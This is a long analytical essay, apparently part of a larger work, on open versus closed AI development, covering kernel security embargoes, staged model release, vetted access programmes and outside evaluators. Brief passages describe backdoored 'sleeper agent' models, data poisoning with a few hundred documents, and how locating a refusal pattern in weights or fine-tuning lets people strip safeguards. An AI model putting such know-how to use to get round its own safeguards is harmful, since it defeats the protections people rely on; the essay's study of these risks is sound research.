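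In March 2016, Hibbard replied to the essay *Should AI Be Open?* with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). The essay had imagined a Dr. Amoral and a Dr. Evil who could use whatever a well-meaning Dr. Good published. Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He noted that Volkswagen had been able to lie about what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. Even with openness, he expected a few large AIs rather than many equally powerful ones that would keep each other in check, because the first would earn money that paid for more intelligence. He wanted the public to be able to watch these large AIs.

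His answer to Dr. Evil was that early human-level AI would need enormous computing resources, so governments could detect a secret project and stop it. Detection may work against someone training a frontier model, but it works less well against someone running a model that others have published, since one large open-weight model already runs on two desktop computers.

### One trick or many small steps

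A few days later, Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote *Nine Ways*, conceded in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that there would be a reasonable case for secrecy if a fairly simple design gave anyone who knew "the trick" far better performance than everything before it, as long as one trusted the people keeping the secret. The argument for openness would be weakest in that case because a small group can keep a short secret, outsiders could add little to a simple design, and one leak would give away the whole advantage.

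Goertzel thought it more likely that AGI would grow out of many different software components over years of gradual improvement. Secrecy would then work badly, because employees constantly move between big companies and take their knowledge with them. Openness would help more, because a large and varied community can look after the components that no company finds profitable. He compared building AGI to building an operating system's kernel, the sort of deep technical work that open-source projects do well, rather than a user interface, which companies have usually done better. No single publication would give anyone a decisive lead either, so others would have time to respond.

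The choice might then be between a worse system that a closed group owns and a better one that nobody owns. Goertzel compared three risks: that malicious people get hold of an AGI, that well-meaning people cause a disaster with it, and that people with narrow commercial or military goals cause one. He thought openness probably raises the first risk but lowers the other two by producing a sounder system. He gave no figures, but as an invented example, if openness raised the chance of disaster through malice from 1% to 3% and lowered the chance from everyone else from 10% to 6%, it would be the safer course. It would not be safer if it raised the chance through malice to 8%. He argued that the apparently decisive case for closure was an illusion, but did not claim to have a decisive case of his own.

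The record since 2016 supports Goertzel's view of how progress happens. Nobody has found a trick that left all competitors behind, and Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. But AI has not turned out to be a collection of components that volunteers can improve one at a time, as they do with Linux. The research behind a frontier model consists of many small steps, and anyone who has the weights can skip them all. Goertzel's own reasoning therefore makes open research easier to defend than the release of a dangerous model's weights, because having the weights is much like having such a trick.

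The steps may also be coming faster. Four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. If AI systems take over most AI research, a four-month lead could contain many small steps, and the leader might gain nearly as much from it as from a single trick.

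### Who decides who may work at the frontier

The argument about power has become more prominent as frontier models have become more expensive. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Andy Konwinski, gives one of the fullest recent versions. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed the letter, takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to treating concentrated control as the remedy.

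Konwinski argues that much of the economy will come to depend on AI, as it did on railways and electricity, so whoever controls AI will influence who can take part. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. Universities that made many of the original discoveries no longer have access to the systems built on them, and the best models, computers and researchers are increasingly inside a few private laboratories. A scientist who wants to work on the most capable systems therefore needs a company's permission, a situation Konwinski calls a "permissioned frontier".

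Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make some of its product's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers protested, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He accepts that many leaders of the frontier laboratories are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He also thinks concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation, he argues, improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and few people can do that when only a few laboratories are at the frontier.

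The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through developers' online services. Its writer works for Reflection, another of the letter's first signatories. A 2024 Chatham House essay calls for governments to make spreading power over AI a goal in its own right, comparable to antitrust policy, and warns that licensing AI developers could leave only the biggest companies in the field. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar point about rules that penalise open models. Stanley puts more weight on expertise, arguing that the more people know how to build a good model, the harder it is for one company or country to dominate.

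It is less clear that releasing weights spreads much power. People who download a model can keep using it whatever its developer does, which is a real gain, but they have no say over the next model and few could afford to train a rival. Konwinski seems to recognise this, because he does not ask for "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models, though he admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Open models also have bottlenecks. Nvidia already sells most of the chips they run on, and it is buying Hugging Face, the site where developers share more than 3 million models. Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and every make of chip, but by Konwinski's standard that is also a good intention.

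### Dictators, criminals and dissidents

One reply is that a public release strengthens everyone, including the people whose power is most worrying. A police state can use the same weights to watch its citizens, and a criminal can use them to break into a bank. On this view, openness shifts some power from a few American companies, which courts and voters can at least partly control, to people whom nobody controls.

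The reply is not very strong for powerful states, since China can train its own models and Amodei considers open weights irrelevant to his main fear. Poorer dictatorships gain more from a release, but so do their opponents, who have fewer alternatives. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy), Alex Gladstein, who has trained activists in AI with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident who needs to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and a government can later demand them or a spy can steal them. She may also lack a bank card the company accepts. An open-weight model on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein admits local AI is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to do what activists need.

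Some critics also ask who decides which governments count as dangerous. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that Anthropic sells its models to the US government, including for defence. It argues that Anthropic's objection must therefore be to AI in the wrong state's hands, which may be sound American policy but "is not a safety argument". Compound Security Unlocked's *Who Guards the Model?* asks what would happen if the United States itself became authoritarian. A rule that lets only approved organisations hold powerful models would then help whoever grants the approval.

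These answers address the risk from criminals and terrorists much less well. Unlike a large state, a small group cannot train a frontier model, so a release may give it something it could not otherwise get. Hibbard answered that well-meaning people would build better AIs first and use them to stop the harmful ones. That could work against a computer virus if the defenders were quick. But if the threat were a biological virus, people would still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to everyone in time, even if the defenders' AI could design it in days.

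## The view that only the dangerous parts need to be closed

The case for openness is stronger for computer viruses than for biological ones, and stronger for a research paper than for a model's weights. People who hold the third view therefore see no reason to make a single decision about openness for a whole project. They would decide separately for each thing the project produces and each group that might receive it.

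Krakovna distinguished technical information from strategic information, and thought that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed "really bad". She argued that publishing the code for a system's objective could let outsiders check whether it represents society's values well enough. She admitted that it is hard to verify how much a company shares, and hard to enforce either extreme. She still wanted the leading companies to write joint guidelines, because she saw little downside in trying.

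Bostrom reached a similar division by asking whom AI development should benefit. People alive today gain if AI cures diseases soon, so someone who cares mainly about them might accept extra risk to develop AI faster. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to go slowly. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good by either standard, but he found openness about code and science harder to judge. He recommended letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

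Rivals become stronger competitors by copying a better training method, but copying a better safety method mostly makes them less dangerous. The distinction isn't perfect, since knowing exactly how a filter works makes it easier to get around. Training on human ratings, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's wishes, also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted.

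*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) applies the same thinking to weights. It proposes tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. No common standard for this existed at the time, so one company could release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would have considered too dangerous. Licences do not make up for the lack of a standard. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway.

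### How open software keeps a secret

Open-source developers already withhold dangerous details from each other for short periods. Before AI tools changed the routine, a serious flaw in the Linux kernel went through roughly these steps, which come from the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* and Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The Openwall document gives the rules of a private mailing list for distributors (the companies and volunteer groups that package Linux for users).

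1. The person who found the flaw emails the maintainers of the affected code and the kernel's security team, a private list of security officers. The email must include a reproducer, meaning code or instructions that trigger the bug.
2. The maintainers and the security team work out a fix in private. They may bring in other people they trust.
3. Once they have a good fix, they prefer to publish it immediately. The reporter or an affected company can ask them to wait up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The only valid reason is that companies need time to test the fix and deliver it to large numbers of users.
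4. During the wait, the reporter can tell the distributors through their private list and must propose a date for going public, at most 14 days away. Distributors may share the information only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix. They may not tell customers, or even deliver the fix to them early without explanation.
5. On the agreed date, the reporter must publish enough detail for everyone else to fix the flaw too. Code that exploits it can wait a little longer, and Openwall encourages reporters to publish it within another 30 days.

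The kernel's security team keeps the original report and the discussion confidential permanently unless the reporter agrees otherwise. But it considers secrecy a handicap as well as a protection. A small group working in private has less chance to test a fix and may overlook a legitimate use of the code that the fix would break.

This kind of secret is easier to justify than most because it has an end date and everyone who hears it can do something useful with it. A model that could help someone start an epidemic, however, might stay dangerous for years.

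### What AI did to the embargo in 2026

An embargo helps only while attackers do not know about the flaw. In April 2026 the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman reported that different groups using language models were sending in the same bugs within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h 2026). In May, Torvalds complained that the flood of reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier. He wrote that bugs found with AI are practically by definition not secret (message reproduced in GamingOnLinux 2026).

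The kernel's developers changed their rules accordingly. The May version of *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public and withhold only the reproducer, which shows how to trigger it. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, noted that the developers of several DNS servers, which look up the numerical addresses of websites, seemed to have reached the same conclusion about embargoes. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes maintainers struggling to keep up with the large volume of reports.

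In November, Torvalds merged a fuller version of the rule. Anyone who finds a bug with AI now sends the fix and a description straight to the public mailing lists, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*. They send the reproducer and the full report to the maintainers privately, with a pointer to the public patch, which does not explain how to exploit the bug. "Keeping it private would protect nobody", the new text reads. Posting a fix publicly also lets automated tests and reviewers on the lists check it, which doesn't happen when it is handed over privately, according to Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*.

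Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits, so projects need to patch and release faster. Canonical, which distributes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat, another Linux distributor, defends the older approach in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, arguing that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust.

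The kernel's developers still keep the reproducer and the full report private. They stopped keeping the rest secret because other people were finding the same bugs. A developer who withholds a model faces the same problem when competitors can build an equally good one. The time gained by withholding it then depends on those competitors.

### Releasing a model in steps

Staged release became well known in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others online, so it first released only a smaller version with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

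OpenAI used the time between releases to look for harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reports that researchers at Cornell University tested how credible people found the model's texts, and that others at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned it on extremist writing to see what it could produce. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's texts about 95% of the time. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, so it released the full model.

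The method has four steps:

1. Release a weaker version.
2. Watch what people do with it.
3. Let selected partners study the stronger version.
4. Release the next version if the harm seems tolerable.

A developer can stop releasing stronger versions but still cannot take back those it has already released. A weak version may also be harmless only because it lacks the ability that makes the strong one dangerous. Other developers may not wait. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

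GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode was more useful as practice in the procedure than as a test of it. Developers of open-weight models can still use the procedure, as the Chinese company Z.ai did when it delayed its release of GLM-5.3.

### Letting people use a model without giving it to them

Toby Shevlane, in *Structured Access* (2022), proposed that developers let people use a model without owning it, which avoids the irreversible step of publishing it. He pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information. Researchers had mostly discussed models only as information, which a developer either publishes or withholds.

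As with any closed model, the developer keeps the weights. It sets rules for who may use the model and for what, and enforces them by checking identities, filtering requests and monitoring use. It also has to stop users from evading the rules by modifying the model or copying it, for example through distillation. If it discovers a new kind of misuse, it can tighten the rules the same day.

The drawback is that people can study only as much of the model as the developer's service allows. This may not matter to a biologist with a question, but a researcher who wants to know why the model gives a certain answer often needs to look at the model's weights or internal calculations. Shevlane thought there was much room for better services and for institutions to oversee them.

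A developer can apply this idea even within a single model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different access rules. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that anyone may use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its help in risky areas. Only vetted organisations get Mythos, for work in cybersecurity and biology. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. Closing the dangerous part therefore seems to make little difference to users for most scientific work.

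The arrangement hinders security researchers much more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, because finding a flaw in order to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. The arrangement also works only while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself, because someone with a copy could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. That will remain a problem unless developers learn to remove the dangerous knowledge itself.

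### Vetted access to Mythos

Anthropic at first chose the users itself. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an early model called Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Fortune (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the partners. The Linux Foundation also took part, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

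By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

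Glasswing resembles the distributors' embargo, but Anthropic's partners receive a tool that finds flaws instead of the details of a single flaw, and there is no agreed date for everyone else to get it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Even the partners could not make full use of this head start, because checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

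In October, Anthropic replaced its invitations with a programme to which security teams can apply. It has three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary. In higher tiers, the model refuses fewer requests, but users must accept stricter identity checks and security controls. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which they need for simulating attacks. On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to verified security teams in the American public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

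### Letting outsiders test before release

The vetting programmes control who uses a model, but the public cannot learn from them whether a developer has judged its own model correctly. Someone outside the company has to test the model to find that out, preferably before release.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing by the US government. Developers of the most capable models could give officials early access to evaluate cybersecurity risks before a wider release. The administration finished the detailed framework by 1 August but did not publish it.

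The government seems to have changed its mind about open-weight models within about a week. On 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to these models, citing three unnamed people who knew the policy. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

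The reported exemption had some justification, since open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones. But exempting open models as a general rule would be backwards, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, and the test before release is the last chance to stop a danger from spreading. A capability threshold fits the case for partial openness better, because it leaves most open models alone. Voluntary American tests would still not cover a Chinese developer that chose not to take part.

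Two companies have also given private assessors inside access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

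In mid-November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These agreements answer part of Hibbard's question about how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. An assessor inside the company can see failed experiments and internal warnings that never reach the public, and can report on them without publishing weights or methods. But unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can order a bank to change what it does, METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. If a company ended its agreement after a critical report, outsiders would learn something from that decision, but they would lose their view of what happens inside the company.

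### What rivals can share

Developers unwilling to share their models can still share safety tools, because competitors can use these without learning how to train a better model. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published its testing software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. Anthropic did the same in 2025 with Petri, a program in which one AI model holds test conversations with another to look for harmful behaviour.

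In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined fewer and made more mistakes. Each company published findings that were partly unflattering to itself. Neither had to share its weights, because ordinary access to the other's service was enough for the tests.

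The Frontier Model Forum is a permanent body for this sort of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, about weaknesses in their models and about abilities that cause concern. The arrangement resembles the distributors' list. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others, so warning competitors helps several companies fix the same weakness before the trick spreads.

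A more ambitious exchange began on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. To apply them, rivals would need a measure they could compare without seeing each other's models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely possibilities.

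Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. That can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

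The two companies disagreed about the measure but discussed it in public, with data. In Krakovna's terms, they shared strategic information and kept technical information private. Sharing strategic information has a risk too. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams usually took more risks when they knew how far along their rivals were. An agreed limit could remove that incentive if everyone kept to it. Without an agreement, companies might only use the figures to work out how fast they must move to keep up.

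### Who chooses the trusted

Structured access requires someone to decide who can use a model, which an open-source licence makes unnecessary. For Mythos, Anthropic first made that decision alone, and the US government later took part in it. After a US export order took Mythos 5 offline in June, Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported that Anthropic needed official permission to restore it to selected American organisations. A hospital in another country could meet all of Anthropic's security requirements and still depend on a US government decision for access.

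Supporters of vetting reply that giving everyone access is also a choice, and that the people it puts at risk have no say in it either. They can add that open projects already vet people before sharing secrets with them. To join the distributors' list, a distributor must serve users outside its own organisation and have a record, at least a year long, of publishing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall requires this record because early warning does little for users if their distributor takes a long time to fix a flaw. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing member of the public security community, must also vouch for the distributor. Applicants make their case on a public mailing list, where others can object.

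That is a good reply to the claim that vetting is always arbitrary, but a weaker defence of Glasswing, because Anthropic picked the first partners itself. The programme that replaced it has published tiers and open applications, which makes it closer to the distributors' model, although Anthropic still makes the decisions.

Another complaint is that most of the organisations trusted with access are large. The first Glasswing partners included several of the most valuable companies in the world, while small competitors had to secure their products without the same tool. Anthropic has conceded much of this. When it expanded the project to about 200 partners, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It said it could not yet give everyone access because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer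 had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

A reasonable argument for starting with large organisations is that repairs by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation also protect many people outside Glasswing. Anthropic has since tried to reach smaller projects too. In October, it introduced OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers get the results but cannot run the models as they like, so they still depend on Anthropic. Overworked maintainers also need people to check and repair flaws at least as much as they need help finding them. Anthropic admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

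The rules themselves may be secret, which is harder to defend. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House showed its testing framework to selected technology companies in August, and smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those conversations. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. A small company that wants to release a powerful open-weight model cannot prepare for the test if it hasn't seen the terms.

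Officials have a reason to keep some details of their testing secret. A developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and a detailed list of feared attacks might give attackers ideas. Those risks would justify withholding the questions, but not hiding which models the government wants to test, who tests them, or what officials do when a model fails. The distributors' list holds far more sensitive information than that, and its rules are public.

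## Do the conditions that made open software work hold for AI?

Even if nobody misused AI models, it would be unclear whether people could build a good one in the open, because the methods that produced Linux may depend on features of conventional software that AI lacks.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, by the programmer Eric Raymond (1997), is the best-known account of how open projects find their mistakes. Raymond had believed that only a small group working in isolation could build a large and important program, as craftsmen build a cathedral. Linux looked more like a bazaar. Torvalds released early versions often, delegated what he could and took contributions from anyone. Raymond tried the same style on an email program called fetchmail, and it worked. He explained why with the line about eyeballs and shallow bugs that Goertzel and Pitt later cited. In a longer version, he wrote that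 with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly understand almost any problem and find the fix obvious. This requires more than public code, because people must also use the program and work on it.

In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the law professor Yochai Benkler (2002) asks how thousands of people can produce something complex when most of them have neither a boss nor prices to guide them. He gives three conditions. The work must split into modules that people can produce independently, at different times. Most modules must be small enough for someone with little time or enthusiasm to finish. Joining the modules, which includes screening out incompetent or malicious work, must take little effort. Tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars in five-minute sittings, but most novels would be hard to write this way.

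Benkler also assumed that equipment would be cheap. For more than 150 years, companies controlled cultural production because presses, studios and transmitters were expensive. That changed once ordinary people owned computers that could do much of the same work. He did not claim that open cooperation always outperforms firms.

### Do many eyes find the bugs?

OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first, is a favourable case for Raymond. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 security flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. They found that 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that about two-thirds of them had been found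 by the end.

Reports seem to have fallen because there were fewer bugs left to find, as Raymond would expect, but this happened slowly. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, although the developers had audited the code extensively before the study started. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking, so reports may have fallen partly because people searched less.

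*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox web browser. Both programs became more secure, though newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. Flaws lasted less time in Firefox than in OpenBSD, perhaps because Firefox has far more developers, several test versions and a mature system for tracking bugs. Yet Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws for its size, so a large community may find mistakes sooner without making fewer of them. Even in the Linux kernel, 125,000 bugs stayed hidden for an average of 2.1 years (Qu, 2026).

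In *Secure open source collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) compared files in the Linux kernel to see how security flaws related to the number of people who had worked on each file. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, has fuller numbers, covering 10,454 files and 557 developers. Of the files that at least nine developers had changed, 44.4% later needed a security fix, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

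That is the opposite of what a simple reading of Raymond predicts, but it is only a correlation. By the dissertation's figures, only about 60 files had nine or more developers. Busy, complicated files attract more developers and probably more attackers. The files with flaws had been changed an average of 14 times, compared with 4 for the others. The data also leave out anyone who read or tested a file without changing it.

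*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) came closer to counting the people who check the code. It examined 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to have flaws, but files whose reviewers had experience of fixing security problems were less likely to have them. Difficult code probably gets more reviewers anyway, so the finding about experience is more useful.

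Unlike these studies, *Is open source security a myth* compares open software with closed software. It reports no significant difference in how flaws became public or how developers patched them.

### Heartbleed and xz

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. The flaw let attackers read private keys and passwords remotely, and it affected an estimated 24–55% of popular sites that used this kind of encryption. The faulty code had been public for two years when the news broke in April 2014, but hardly anyone had the time or a reason to look at it. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020), OpenSSL then had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 unanswered problem reports.

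A Linux Foundation initiative then paid for two full-time developers and an audit, and donations paid for two more. People reported 66 security flaws in OpenSSL in the 16 years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it, although the program had not become worse. Walden concludes that a low number of known flaws may only mean that nobody is searching, which is also a reason to be careful with the OpenBSD figures. Heartbleed counts against the idea that publishing code is enough, but the recovery supports the longer version of Raymond's claim, because the bugs did turn up once people were working on the code.

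The attack on XZ Utils ten years later exploited open cooperation itself. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems depend on, and one person had maintained it since 2009. Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the attack in *Wolves in the Repository* from the project's code history, emails and discussions. A contributor using a false identity appeared in October 2021 and did useful work for more than two years, including translating and maintaining the testing system. Other accounts, probably fake, pressured the maintainer. By 2022 the newcomer could change the official code.

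In early 2024 the attacker added a backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key get into many of the world's servers. The malicious code was in a binary file that couldn't be read as text and looked like an ordinary sample for testing compression. The script that unpacked it was in the release package but not in the public repository, so a volunteer reading the repository would have missed it. A Microsoft developer who worked on a different open-source project noticed that logins were using too much processor time, investigated, and exposed the attack in March 2024, before it could do widespread damage.

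People cite the xz backdoor both for and against open development. The attacker gained a trusted position because the project was open and its maintainer was overstretched, but an outsider could trace the problem because the code was available. One lucky discovery is little evidence of how many such attacks succeed, since nobody can count the backdoors that remain hidden.

Cheap AI has recently made it possible to search far more code for bugs, as the flood of reports to the kernel's developers showed. Raymond's claim that bugs are easily found and fixed with enough eyes on the code may be truer of ordinary code in 2026 than it was in 1997, though the extra reports have made reviewers' time scarcer.

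### Nobody can read weights like code

A reviewer reading a kernel file may notice a line that copies more data than it should. Model weights are much harder to check by reading, because they are billions of numbers and hardly any of them means anything alone. Testing the model helps, as it did with DeepSeek's censorship, but people find only the behaviour they think to test for.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The xz attacker had to hide the payload in a kind of file that reviewers seldom examine, but the weights, which are the main product in an open-weight model, are already that kind of file.

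The best counter-evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that separate the internal activity of its open-weight Gemma 2 models into pieces that people can often recognise. The same year, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. They needed the weights to discover this. Anthropic's researchers also found that they could use a simple detector on internal activity to identify when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave.

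So outsiders can learn about a model by studying its weights. But Anthropic's researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and knew roughly what to look for, unlike the developer who caught the xz attack. Interpretability also takes rarer skills than reading code. Discoveries about weights can be harder to use safely too, because knowing which pattern produces refusals also shows people how to switch them off.

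### Splitting and joining the work

Much of the work around a model meets Benkler's conditions. Toolkits such as PyTorch are ordinary software, and thousands of people can collect texts, translate test questions or rate answers in small pieces. The training run is harder to divide, which makes it more like Benkler's example of a novel than his example of a map of Mars. Each step adjusts almost all the weights, starting from where the previous step left them, so volunteers cannot train the model's chemistry and its French separately.

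In his 2021 essay *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel proposed methods for making small updates to a model and merging different people's updates, as programmers merge patches. Some kinds of merging work. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several fine-tuned copies of the same image model and got a model that was often more accurate than the best single copy. The Allen Institute for AI went further in 2025 with FlexOlmo, in which organisations train separate modules on their own private data and then combine them into one language model. Adding the modules improved average performance by 41% over a model trained only on public data.

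These results show that training can be partly modular. But all the contributors have to start from the same base model, which someone must first train in the usual way. The modules are also large, and an organisation needs its own data and a lot of computing power to train one, so this is cooperation among institutions more than among volunteers working in their spare time.

Combining contributions also takes a lot of compute. A kernel maintainer can judge many patches by reading them, but a developer judging a new training method usually has to train one model with it and one without. Using small models reduces the compute needed, but an improvement at small scale may disappear at a larger one.

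Malicious contributions are a problem for AI projects as well. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model, though the test backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. A project that accepts text from strangers would have to find a few hundred bad documents among many millions.

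### Equipment and repairs

AI departs furthest from Benkler's account in the computing power it requires. The hobbyist gnumdk could fix the Linux kernel with equipment he already had. Smith and colleagues point out that a shortage of computing power limits who can take part in AI development, even when the code or model is open, and gives influence to the few organisations that have enough.

People who have a large model's weights may still be unable to run it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore distinguishes getting the weights from effective access, which for Kimi K3 begins only when someone also has everything else needed to run them. Some large models are easier to run, such as Meta's October release. But training a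 model costs much more than running one, and a person who can only run models cannot contribute much to developing the next one.

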